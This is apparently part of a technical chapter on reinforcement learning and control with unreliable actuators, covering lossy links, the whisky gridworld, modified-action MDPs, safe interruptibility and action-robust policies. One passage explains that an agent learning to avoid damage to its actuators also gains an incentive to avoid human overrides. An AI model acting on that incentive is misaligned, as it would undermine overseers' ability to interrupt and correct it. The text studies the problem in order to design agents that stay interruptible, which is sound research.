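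For both kinds of fault, and for any other random $b$ that is redrawn at each step, the best gain is $a\,E[b]/E[b^2]$. When the actuator's strength varies with mean 1 and variance $v$, this equals $a/(1+v)$. When the actuator works fully with probability $p$ and otherwise fails completely, $b$ is always 1 or 0, so $E[b]$ and $E[b^2]$ both equal $p$ and the best gain stays at $a$.

The robot should still not send bigger commands to make up for lost ones. Certainty equivalence would lead to bigger commands, because it replaces $b$ with its average $p$ and gives a gain of $a/p$. At $p = 0.6$ this gain is 2, so even the gain of 1.2 is cautious by comparison. With a gain of 2, commands that arrive throw the robot over to the other side, at 80 per cent of its previous lean, and the growth factor is 0.96, compared with 0.58 at a gain of 1.2.

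When commands are penalized, losses can make the best command larger. With $r = 1$ and a penalty only for commands that arrive, the best gain rises from 0.79 on a perfect link to 1.02 at $p = 0.5$, while variable strength with $v = 1$ lowers it to 0.54. Losses can raise the gain because later corrections may fail to arrive, so a lean left uncorrected now will probably lead to a larger total penalty than a bigger correction made while the link works.

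The motors could also repeat the last command they received, like the device in the bandit problem with lost messages. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues) compares this design numerically with doing nothing and finds that doing nothing seems to work better. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola, 2019) describes earlier work in which neither design is always better. In that work, doing nothing performs better when losses are frequent or the penalty on commands is small, and both designs keep the system stable over the same range of loss rates.

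The threshold of 0.31 concerns the average squared lean, which rare but very large leans can dominate. At $p = 0.2$ that average grows without bound, yet the robot is nearly upright most of the time, because each command that arrives removes all of the lean except the latest bump. About 1 per cent of the time, the last 20 commands have all been lost, and a bump from before the gap has grown 38-fold. Ding and colleagues distinguish mean-square stability from a weaker kind, which requires only that very large states stay improbable. The equation meets the weaker standard at $p = 0.2$, but a real robot that has fallen over doesn't stand up again when the next command arrives.

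### Knowing whether a command arrived

The controller may or may not find out that a command got through. Researchers name the two cases after internet protocols. A *TCP-like* link sends back an acknowledgement for each command that arrives, and a *UDP-like* link doesn't. Casbolt and colleagues point out that, unlike real TCP, a TCP-like link doesn't resend a lost command, because by then the controller has a newer and better one to send.

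If the robot measures its lean exactly at every step, acknowledgements cannot improve its best achievable performance. The current lean already reflects whatever the last command did, and an acknowledgement gives no information about whether the next command will arrive.

Casbolt and colleagues claim otherwise. They present a proof that, when the state is known exactly, a link without acknowledgements always has a strictly higher cost than one with them, unless every command arrives or none does. In their proof, the gap scales with $p(1-p)$. The proof appears to be mistaken, because its cost formula for the acknowledged link omits the variance caused by future losses, and acknowledgements only report past ones. For a single step of the balancing robot, as the penalty on commands shrinks to zero, the formula predicts no error beyond that caused by the bumps, even if 40 per cent of commands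 never arrive. Their controller for the acknowledged link also uses the gain $a/p$, which performed so badly above.

Acknowledgements become valuable when the robot can't see its lean clearly. Suppose it estimates a lean of 5 degrees and commands a correction of 6, and each command arrives with probability $p = 0.6$. The next lean will be near 0 if the command arrives and near 6 if it doesn't. With no acknowledgement and no sensor reading, the best estimate is 2.4 degrees, which is wrong in both cases. In general, not knowing whether a command $u$ arrived adds $p(1-p)u^2$ to the variance of the robot's estimate, so larger commands make the estimate less certain. An acknowledgement removes this extra variance.

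To put a figure on it, suppose that every sensor reading that arrives is exact but half of them are lost. Solving the balancing problem with free commands and $p = 0.6$ gives:

| Link to the motors | Gain on the estimated lean | Long-run mean square lean |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 1.2 | 6.0 $\sigma^2$ |
| Unacknowledged, best gain | 0.84 | 12.7 $\sigma^2$ |
| Unacknowledged, gain left at 1.2 | 1.2 | 20.7 $\sigma^2$ |

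Acknowledgement roughly halves the cost in this example. It also lets the robot tolerate a worse link, since the lowest workable arrival rate is 0.31 with acknowledgements and 0.44 without. If every reading arrived, the mean square lean would be 2.4 $\sigma^2$ with or without acknowledgements. The best gain falls from 1.2 to 0.84 on the unacknowledged link, so a robot that may not learn whether its commands arrived has a reason for caution, even though each command arrives either in full or not at all.

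Schenato and colleagues show that an acknowledged link has one critical arrival rate for commands and another for sensor readings, and that neither depends on the other. For an unacknowledged link, the two rates are coupled, so a worse sensor link requires a better command link. The unacknowledged system can be kept stable only at a strict subset of the arrival rates that work for the acknowledged one.

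The *separation principle* holds if a designer can separately build the best possible state estimator and choose the gain as though the state were known exactly, then multiply the estimate by the gain to get the best controller. Schenato and colleagues prove that it holds for links that acknowledge which commands arrived, with lost and noisy sensor readings. The estimator can then subtract the effects of those commands, so their size doesn't affect the estimate's accuracy.

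Without acknowledgements and with noisy readings, separation fails, and Schenato and colleagues use a counterexample to show that the best controller is in general nonlinear. One reason is probably that a command now also helps test whether commands are getting through. Even a poor sensor can show whether a correction of 6 degrees took effect, but it can't do so for a correction of half a degree. The best command may therefore not be proportional to the estimated lean. If the readings that do arrive are free of noise and show the whole state, the best controller is linear again, as in the example with half the readings lost, though its gain must still account for how accurate later estimates will be.

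Later papers test how much acknowledgement is needed. *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements* (Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola) finds that the best controller becomes nonlinear even if only some acknowledgements are lost at random. Late acknowledgements do less harm. *Optimal output-feedback control and separation principle for Markov jump linear systems* (Impicciatore, Zacchia Lun and colleagues, 2021) proves a separation principle for links whose losses come in bursts, when information about the command link's condition arrives one step late.

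Separation also holds if the controller sends several future commands in each message, much as Wikman and colleagues' agent sends a table of actions. Fischer, Hekler and colleagues prove this in *Optimal Sequence-Based LQG Control over TCP-like Networks Subject to Random Transmission Delays* (2012) for links with random delays and losses, where the motors work through a stored sequence until a newer one arrives. Their proof assumes that acknowledgements arrive within the same time step. Real networks don't guarantee that, so they treat the TCP-like case as an upper limit on how well a controller could do over a real TCP or UDP connection.

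### How far the results carry over to reinforcement learning

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows $a$, $v$ and $p$. A learner can estimate them from data, at least in linear systems. In *Provably stable learning control of linear dynamics with multiplicative noise*, Coppens and Patrinos (2022) fit a model to recorded trajectories, then choose the controller that performs best against the worst noise distribution still consistent with the data. The controller starts out very cautious and becomes less so as data accumulate. It keeps the system stable with high probability and approaches the true optimum at a rate inversely proportional to the number of samples. The method only requires estimating the second moments of the noise, which is much easier than learning its whole distribution. Coppens and Patrinos also list earlier work that applies policy iteration and policy gradients,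 two standard reinforcement-learning methods, to linear systems with multiplicative noise.

Outside linear systems with quadratic costs, the separate results don't hold equally well, and certainty equivalence is the first to fail. Suppose the robot's motors can correct at most 1 degree per step. Once the lean passes 5 degrees, it grows by more than 1 degree per step, and even reliable motors can't bring the robot back. If commands are also penalized, rougher floors justify larger commands to keep a wider safety margin, so the best command now depends on $\sigma^2$. Similarly, random slips would move the cliff-path agent's best route away from the edge, whether they came from the ground or from its own feet.

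Limits on commands can complicate the optimal policy even in a one-variable linear system. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2017) solves a case where $a$ and $b$ are both random and the permitted commands scale with the size of the state. The optimal policy in this case is piecewise linear instead of a single gain. The model doesn't cover fixed limits, like the robot's 1 degree per step.

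The advice to act cautiously when motor strength varies assumes, as the linear model does, that larger commands produce larger errors. This is roughly true of many robots. But an agent choosing between "left", "right" and "forward" can't choose a smaller "left", so an unreliable actuator may instead change which route is best. Doing nothing isn't necessarily cautious either, for example when a robot is already falling over.

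The argument about acknowledgements doesn't require linearity, so it applies much more generally. In any MDP where the agent sees the full state, knows how the channel behaves, and faces failures that don't depend on earlier ones, a report on whether its last command was executed can't raise its best achievable return. In a partially observable problem, the report can improve the agent's belief about the hidden state, and it can't lower the best achievable return because the agent can ignore it. But an agent that is still learning how often its commands fail might find the report useful whether or not it sees the full state.

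Discounting makes the uncertainty threshold easy to miss in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total expected cost is finite as long as $\gamma$ times the growth factor is below 1. For the balancing robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, this raises the threshold for $v$ from 2.27 to about 3.4. At $v = 3$ the mean square lean grows by 8 per cent per step under the best possible policy, yet the discounted cost is finite, so a learning algorithm could converge on that policy without any sign of trouble. Ending each training episode when the robot falls would also hide the threshold, because it caps the cost of a failure. A designer who cares about stability would have to check it separately, for example by running the trained policy for much longer than a training episode.

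## Why learning algorithms disagree about modified actions

A learning algorithm has to learn from experience which policy is best for an unreliable channel. Common algorithms trained in the same environment, with the same faults, can settle on different policies. The usual example is a small grid in which an agent can damage its own control over its actions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes an agent that walks to a gold coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A flask of whisky in the agent's way gives a reward of 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so nine in ten moves are random from then on. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, and the designers want it to walk round the flask.

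Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, drank the whisky on this grid when trained with the Q-learning update rule and learned to avoid it when trained with the Sarsa rule.

### What a drink costs

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the detour as six steps, which earns 50 − 6 = 44. The straight path through the flask takes four steps, so an agent that drank and kept full control would earn 5 + 50 − 4 = 51.

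A drunk agent earns much less. As a simplification, take a single row of six cells with the flask in the third and the gold in the sixth, and let the agent keep choosing "right". It moves right with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and left with probability 0.225. The rest of the time it bumps into a wall. If $h_i$ is the average number of steps needed to get from cell $i$ to the next cell for the first time, then

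$$h_1 = \frac{1}{0.325}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1 + 0.225\,h_{i-1}}{0.325}$$

Adding $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_5$ gives about 23 steps from the flask to the gold, where a sober agent needs three. Drinking therefore earns about 31 on average. The original grid has three rows, which give a drunk agent more room to wander, so drinking earns even less there.

The whisky's reward is worth five steps and the shorter route saves two more, so drinking is worthwhile only if the loss of control adds fewer than seven steps. In the single-row version, it adds about 20. Drinking would be worthwhile at exploration rates below about 0.7; at 0.5, for example, the loss of control would add only three steps.

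Q-learning arrives at a value of 51 whatever the exploration rate. When a drunk agent moves right, it gets one cell closer to the gold, and the update adds the value of the best action from there. Random moves to the left update the estimate for "left" instead. Ignoring discounting, the cell next to the gold has a value of 49, the one before it 48 and the flask's cell 47. The first step has a reward of −1 and the whisky adds 5, which makes 51. Even dozens of random steps in every episode don't lower this estimate, because each executed move has the outcome assumed in the estimate for that move.

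Sarsa's target uses the action the agent takes next, which is usually random after the agent drinks. Its value estimates for the drunken states therefore fall until the detour has a higher estimated value.

Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning, since only on-policy methods take account of the agent's own faults. But their own experiment complicates this explanation. The full Rainbow program uses multi-step returns, which add up several rewards the agent received before adding an estimated value. They switched this feature off because, with three-step returns, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, which they call partial on-policy behaviour. The three-step update still ends with the value of the best available action, but it also includes the consequences of the two moves after the first, which are mostly random because of the whisky.

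### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt argue that the on-policy and off-policy labels don't predict how an algorithm responds. Their modified-action MDP makes it possible to say what does. It adds one part to the usual five:

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{M}} = (S, A, P, P_A, R, \gamma)$$

Here the agent supplies a *virtual policy* $\pi$, and $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that the channel then executes action $a$ in state $s$. The resulting distribution of executed actions is the *empirical policy*. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the two policies are equal. The best virtual policy has the highest expected return after the channel modifies its actions.

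For the whisky, the rule is simple:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{before drinking} \\ 0.1\,\pi(a \mid s) + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4} & \text{after drinking} \end{cases}$$

$P_A$ takes the whole policy as input instead of a single command, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting the agent proceed.

In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can maximise the total reward directly, solve the equation behind Q-learning, or look for a policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values, and the solution is the same. When the channel modifies actions, these three problems can have different solutions, and an algorithm's behaviour depends on which one it solves.

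### One update, three choices of next action

Q-learning and the two possible versions of Sarsa all update the value of the executed action $a$, and differ only in which next action $a'$ they use in the target $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$. Because $a$ is the action that was executed, the reward and the next state follow the ordinary functions $R$ and $P$, whatever command the policy gave. The channel can therefore affect the learned values only through $a'$.

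In Q-learning, $a'$ is the highest-valued action in the next state. The values settle where

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

This equation doesn't contain $P_A$. It is the same equation that defines the optimal values of the unmodified MDP, so Q-learning finds the policy that would be best if the channel were perfect.

*Virtual Sarsa* draws $a'$ from the agent's policy only for the update, and the agent then acts separately through the channel. It is on-policy in that $a'$ comes from the current policy. But as exploration fades, that policy settles on the highest-valued action, so virtual Sarsa ends up with the same values as Q-learning.

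*Empirical Sarsa* uses the next executed action, so its values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\, E_{a' \sim P_A(\pi,\, s')}\!\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

For a given policy, empirical Sarsa learns the true value of executing $a$ now and letting the channel modify later actions. The policy then picks the $a$ with the highest value, as though the channel would execute that choice unchanged.

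Direct reward maximisation needs no such equation. An evolution strategy, for example, tries whole policies, compares their total rewards and keeps variants of the better ones. A policy's total reward already reflects the channel's effect on it, so the policy with the highest total reward is by definition optimal for the modified problem. The search may still get stuck on a policy that is better only than similar ones. It also makes no use of the MDP's structure, and in one of Langlois and Everitt's environments it needed orders of magnitude more data than the other methods.

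The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table of values, suitable step sizes and unlimited trials of every action in every state. The last condition is harder to meet here than in an ordinary MDP, because an action counts as tried only if it is executed. If a safety program stops the delivery robot every time it heads for the stairs, the robot never executes that move, however often its policy explores. A Q-learner trained on executed actions therefore gets no evidence about the move, and its estimate for it keeps its initial value.

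### When the present modification matters

Empirical Sarsa ignores modification of the current action, but this does no harm in the whisky grid. The random moves have the same distribution whatever the agent chooses, so a drunk agent's best choice is still the move that would be best if carried out. The important decision is whether to drink the whisky, and the agent makes it before its actions are modified.

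The robot with swapped turns does worse. Suppose its wheel sensors log the turns it makes, and the parcel is on its right. The log correctly shows that right turns lead to the parcel, so the policy commands "right". The robot then turns left, and the log records another poor result for "left". Nothing in this data leads the policy to command "left". Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa fail in this way, whereas a search over whole policies would find that commanding "left" earns more reward.

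Langlois and Everitt built an extreme case of this, a bandit with three arms that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The channel executes arm $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$, which favours the arms the policy tends not to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the first arm every time. The channel then executed it only 2 per cent of the time, and their average reward was −0.46, worse than the 0 they would have averaged by choosing at random.

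The evolution strategy earned an average of 0.55. Its final policies chose the worst arm 65 per cent of the time on average and the middle arm 33 per cent. This mix beats always choosing the worst arm, which would earn 0.46, because giving the middle arm some probability makes the channel execute the middle arm less often too.

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did worst, at −0.54. Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing greedily from a table of values. REINFORCE raises an action's probability after a good result and lowers it after a bad one. When the third arm gave a reward of −1, the update made the policy less likely to choose it, which made this channel execute it more often. The final policies almost never chose the third arm, so the channel executed it about 69 per cent of the time. Langlois and Everitt don't characterise the method's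 behaviour in general, so their theorems don't cover a widely used family of algorithms.

Empirical Sarsa can also fail to converge. The counterexample uses the channel that replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy is certain to choose action 3. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode with rewards of 2 and −2, respectively, while action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9.

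Action 2 is never worth choosing, so let the policy choose action 3 with probability $p$ and action 1 otherwise. As long as $p$ is below 1,

$$Q(3) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,2(1-p) + p\,Q(3)\,] = 2 + \frac{0.8}{1-0.9p}$$

This is always more than 2, the value of action 1, so the greedy policy should choose action 3 with certainty. But then the channel intervenes. Executing action 3 once and continuing with that policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 looks better. No policy is greedy with respect to its own values. (The published proof contains slips in its arithmetic, but its conclusion holds.)

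The contradiction does not depend on exact certainty, since it also arises if the channel intervenes whenever the policy chooses action 3 more than 95 per cent of the time. It occurs because the channel reacts abruptly to the policy. The whisky channel always mixes the choice with the same amount of randomness, and for a channel like that the empirical Sarsa equation has exactly one solution.

### The whisky test

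Langlois and Everitt ran the four kinds of algorithm on a smaller whisky grid, four cells wide and two high instead of six by three. They also made the whisky stronger, because random moves are less of a handicap on a small grid. After a drink, the channel replaced 90 per cent of the chosen actions with random ones biased away from the gold. Of these random actions, 40 per cent were left, 40 per cent down, 10 per cent right and 10 per cent up. An agent that kept choosing "right" would move right 19 per cent of the time and left 36 per cent, so it would tend to drift away from the gold, whereas the drunk agent in the original grid drifts slowly towards it.

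| Algorithm | Usual label | Next action in the target | Modifications reflected in what it learns | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | The highest-valued one | None | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | A draw from the policy | None | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | The one executed | Future ones only | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | None; it compares total rewards | Present and future | No |

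The main text reports 15 training runs per algorithm and $10^8$ steps, but the appendix gives ten runs of $10^7$ steps. Each algorithm's final policies agreed across the ten runs in the appendix.

These results match the theory. They also show that the on-policy label is a poor guide to an algorithm's response, since three on-policy methods differ in the last column. The two that avoid the whisky also behaved differently in the bandit with the inverting channel. Predicting the response requires knowing which next action the algorithm's target uses, if it has a target.

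The test is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. The designers chose the whisky's strength to make drinking clearly bad, and the tabular agents trained for a very large number of steps for such a small grid. Rainbow uses a neural network, so its results are better evidence that the difference persists under function approximation, although Leike and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of their 20 training runs. They left out A2C, the policy-gradient method they tested on their other grids, because it has no exploration rate that the whisky could raise.

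### Recording the command instead

All of these results assume that the learner records the executed action. If it records the command instead, then in its data a drunk agent's command "right" leads right only about a third of the time, and Q-learning's values for the drunken states fall. In the single-row version, drinking is then worth about 31 and the detour 44. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would both learn to avoid the whisky in this case. The folding argument applies again, because the whisky's effect is now part of the transition function.

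The change takes no extra work if the software already has access to both actions, and it doesn't alter the algorithm. It would also help the robot with the swapped turns, because the parcel would now be credited to the command "left" in its log.

Like folding, it fails when the supervisor's decision depends on the agent's choices in other states, or when old data contain only executed actions.

In the original whisky grid, the random moves come from the agent's own exploration, so it isn't obvious which action counts as the command. If the designer recorded the greedy action, the learning algorithm would credit the result of every exploratory move to that action and would never record a trial of the others. Langlois and Everitt's version avoids this because the agent supplies a policy that already includes 10 per cent exploration, and the whisky adds its randomness afterwards. A designer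 who wants the agent to learn about its own unreliability must similarly separate the randomness used for learning from the randomness that is a fault.

### Damage and overrides

Q-learning's failure to account for modifications is sometimes what the designer wants. If a supervisor steers a car back onto the road during training but won't be there afterwards, the car shouldn't learn to rely on the help.

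In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if its policy, despite interruptions during training, approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa doesn't, but a simple change to the algorithm makes it safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any action modification, including those that depend on the whole policy.

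The guarantee applies in the limit of learning, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore can't let the stop button work every time. They cap the probability that a press takes effect and raise the cap towards 1 as training goes on. One schedule that satisfies their proof sets the cap at $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With $c = 1$, about 7 per cent of presses could still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but slows the agent's learning about what the interrupted actions would have done. If the button exists to prevent accidents, the designer may reasonably give up the guarantee so that every press takes effect.

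Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after they changed their program to update on the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent proposed. Recording the proposed action solves the whisky problem, but here it would have removed Rainbow's indifference.

An algorithm that learns to avoid damaging its own actuators also gains a reason to avoid being overridden, because both damage and overrides can lower its reward by changing what it does. Langlois and Everitt suggest one solution, in which the designer decides case by case whether a modification counts as part of the environment. For the delivery robot, the log could record the command when a worn motor distorts it and the executed action when a person overrides it. This requires a way to distinguish the two cases, and it is unclear what to record when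 a worn motor distorts the override as well.

### Tests on language models

Two papers from 2026 tested language models in the whisky grid. Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote out all their moves at the start of each episode. The instructions described the whisky only as an item worth 5 points and did not mention random actions. With a fixed prompt, both models went through the whisky in every episode of the final round and earned 1 point, the total for drinking it and making four moves without reaching the gold. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

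In another condition, each model reviewed its attempts and their rewards after every three episodes and rewrote its own instructions. Both models learned to avoid the flask after one round, and in the final round they earned a median of 44. The models' weights never changed, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But the review compared the total rewards of whole plans, as direct reward maximisation does, and it had the effect one would expect from the theory. The evidence is limited to three random seeds per model. The task also penalised drinking more heavily than the original does, because a model that has committed to four moves can't keep steering towards the gold.

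Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models that chose one move at a time, without training them on the task. Average scores on the whisky grid ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45, and they consider the grid nearly solved. These scores don't clearly show whether the models avoided the whisky. Under the original rules, the detour earns at most 44 and drinking earns far less on average, so neither policy should average 47.9. Perhaps the random moves were weaker in this version or didn't take effect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training, but on four other grids, so their results don't show how GRPO responds to the whisky.

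## Planning for the worst the actuators may do

A designer often has to choose a policy before knowing how the actuators will fail. One option is a *robust policy*, a fixed policy chosen to do as well as possible under the worst disturbance in a stated set. It works from the first step without diagnosing the fault, but it may give up reward to guard against failures that never happen.

### Robust Markov decision processes

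A *robust MDP* replaces the single transition function $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; E_{\pi,P}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers know only that between 5 and 20 per cent of its forward moves will fail. Each failure rate in that range gives one member of the set, and the robot is judged by its return under the worst one.

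One can also describe worst-case planning as a game against an adversary. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary chooses the transition probabilities and can base its choices on everything that has happened so far. The paper also uses the game to state safety guarantees, such as a minimum probability of staying safe whatever the adversary does.

Finding the best robust policy for an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard, as Xu and colleagues point out, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Most work therefore assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this assumption to keep the problem tractable. A planner can then work out values one state at a time:

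$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)} \left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

The designer still has to say which transition functions are possible, and it is often unclear where such a set should come from. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoid this difficulty by giving the adversary some control over the agent's actions. The designer then has to supply only one number, $\alpha$, for how much control the adversary has. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step size in Q-learning.)

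### Replacing an action or blending into it

In their *probabilistic* criterion, the agent's action is executed with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise the adversary's action is. If $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy, the executed actions follow

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

The whisky's effect has the same form, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and random moves in place of the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues intend this criterion to represent abrupt interruptions, such as someone pushing a robot. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies it to drones that must avoid each other.

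Their *noisy* criterion blends the two actions at every step. If the agent commands $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the executed action is

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

With actions between −1 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a command of 1 is executed as something between 0.8 and 1. This criterion represents a steady interfering force, like the extra load on a robot that is heavier than expected. It only makes sense for continuous actions, because there is no action one tenth of the way from "left" to "forward" on a grid.

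The probabilistic criterion always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. To see why, write the best worst-case value of a state as

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{b} Q(s,b)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$ now and facing the adversary from the next step on. The agent's choice matters only if it is executed, and the adversary's only if the agent's is not. Neither has to guess what the other will do, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. It simply picks the action with the highest $Q$, as though this command were certain to get through. Its caution comes from the values of later states, where a misfire might be expensive.

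The noisy criterion combines the agent's action with the adversary's, and being predictable can lower the agent's reward. A counterexample from Tessler and colleagues has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. If the agent always commands 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is $(1-2\alpha)^2$. If the agent tosses a coin between 1 and −1, the adversary doesn't know which way to push, so its best choice is 0 and the reward is $(1-\alpha)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the coin toss earns 0.81 instead of 0.64, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it earns 0.25 instead of 0.

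The probabilistic criterion is a special case of a robust MDP, which follows from the folding argument. For any fixed adversary policy, one can fold the misfires into the environment:

$$P_{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha \sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

Each adversary policy gives a transition function and a matching reward function, and these pairs form the uncertainty set. The best policy against the adversary is therefore the best policy for the worst MDP in the set. Not every robust MDP can be described with such an adversary, because some include events that none of the agent's actions could cause, such as a floor giving way.

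### A short path beside a drop

Suppose the delivery robot can reach its destination by a five-step path along the edge of a loading dock or by a nine-step path well away from it. Each step costs 1 and falling off costs 100. An adversary that takes over on the edge will always push the robot off, so the robot survives all five steps with probability $(1-\alpha)^5$. Ignoring steps lost to misfires, the short path costs

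$$5 + 100\,\bigl[1 - (1-\alpha)^5\bigr]$$

on average, against 9 for the detour. The costs are equal when the chance of a fall is 4 per cent, which happens at $\alpha$ of about 0.8 per cent. Counting the lost steps would raise this only to about 0.9 per cent.

If each misfire instead sends the robot in one of four directions at random, only a quarter of misfires push it off the dock. The threshold is then about four times as high, at 3.3 per cent.

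| Misfire rate | Short path, adversarial misfires | Short path, random misfires | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 2% | 14.6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 5% | 27.6 | 11.1 | 9 |
| 10% | 46.0 | 16.9 | 9 |

At misfire rates between 0.8 and 3.3 per cent, the best route depends on whether the misfires are random or all push towards the edge. At 2 per cent, a robot that plans for the worst takes the detour. This wastes 1.5 per trip if the misfires are random, but saves 5.6 if they all push towards the edge, as they might if the left motor cuts out and the drop is on the left.

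### Computing the robust policy

Tessler and colleagues give a policy-iteration algorithm for the probabilistic criterion, which improves the two policies in turn:

1. Start with any policy for the adversary.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy. This is an ordinary MDP, so any standard method will do.
3. Calculate the value of each state when these two policies play against each other.
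4. In each state, change the adversary's action to the one with the lowest immediate reward plus discounted next value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

In the loading dock example, suppose the adversary starts by always moving the robot towards its destination. The agent's best response is to take the short path. In step 4, the adversary finds that pushing the robot off the edge is far worse for the agent, and switches to doing that. If $\alpha$ is above the threshold, the agent then switches to the detour.

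A softer version changes the adversary only part of the way in each round, by mixing a fraction $\eta$ of the new policy into the old one. If $v_k$ is the value after round $k$ and $v^*$ the best worst-case value, then

$$\lVert v_k - v^* \rVert_\infty \le (1 - \eta + \gamma\eta)\, \lVert v_{k-1} - v^* \rVert_\infty$$

where the bars denote the largest error in any state. With $\eta = 1$ the error shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per round, so 22 rounds are enough to cut it tenfold when $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 0.99 and the same guarantee takes about 230 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate errors better, although they don't prove it.

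The values approach $v^*$ from above, because the agent always plays its best response to an adversary that may not yet have found its most harmful strategy. A designer who stops early therefore tends to overestimate how well the robot copes.

The noisy criterion allows a similar algorithm with the same rate $\gamma$, but step 4 is harder because the effect of the adversary's action depends on the agent's. Each state requires solving a small game instead of picking the lowest number from a list.

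This algorithm requires a known MDP. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to learn a robust policy from experience. It is motivated by cases such as patients who forget, refuse or exceed the medication that a program recommends. The paper's algorithm trains in a simulator without faults and adds the misfires itself. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action value, and uses the optimistic estimates to choose the agent's actions and the pessimistic ones to choose the adversary's. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates bounds how far the current policy is from the best robust one.

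For an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

for small $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than this even in an ordinary MDP, so guarding against misfires adds almost nothing to the worst-case amount of data needed. Algorithms for general two-player games can solve the same problem, but their guarantees are worse by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. For a robot with four actions and 50-step episodes, those factors are 4 and 2,500. General game algorithms have to allow for the two players' actions interacting, which can't happen here.

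These bounds apply to problems small enough to store in a table. Liu and colleagues also report that their algorithm earned much more reward than a non-robust learner in tests with disturbed actions, and that it converged faster than an earlier robust method that used Q-learning-style updates.

### Adversarial training on simulated robots

To handle continuous movement, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They added a third network for the adversary. They describe the method as a heuristic because the convergence proof does not apply to neural networks and because the best policy under the noisy criterion may not be deterministic.

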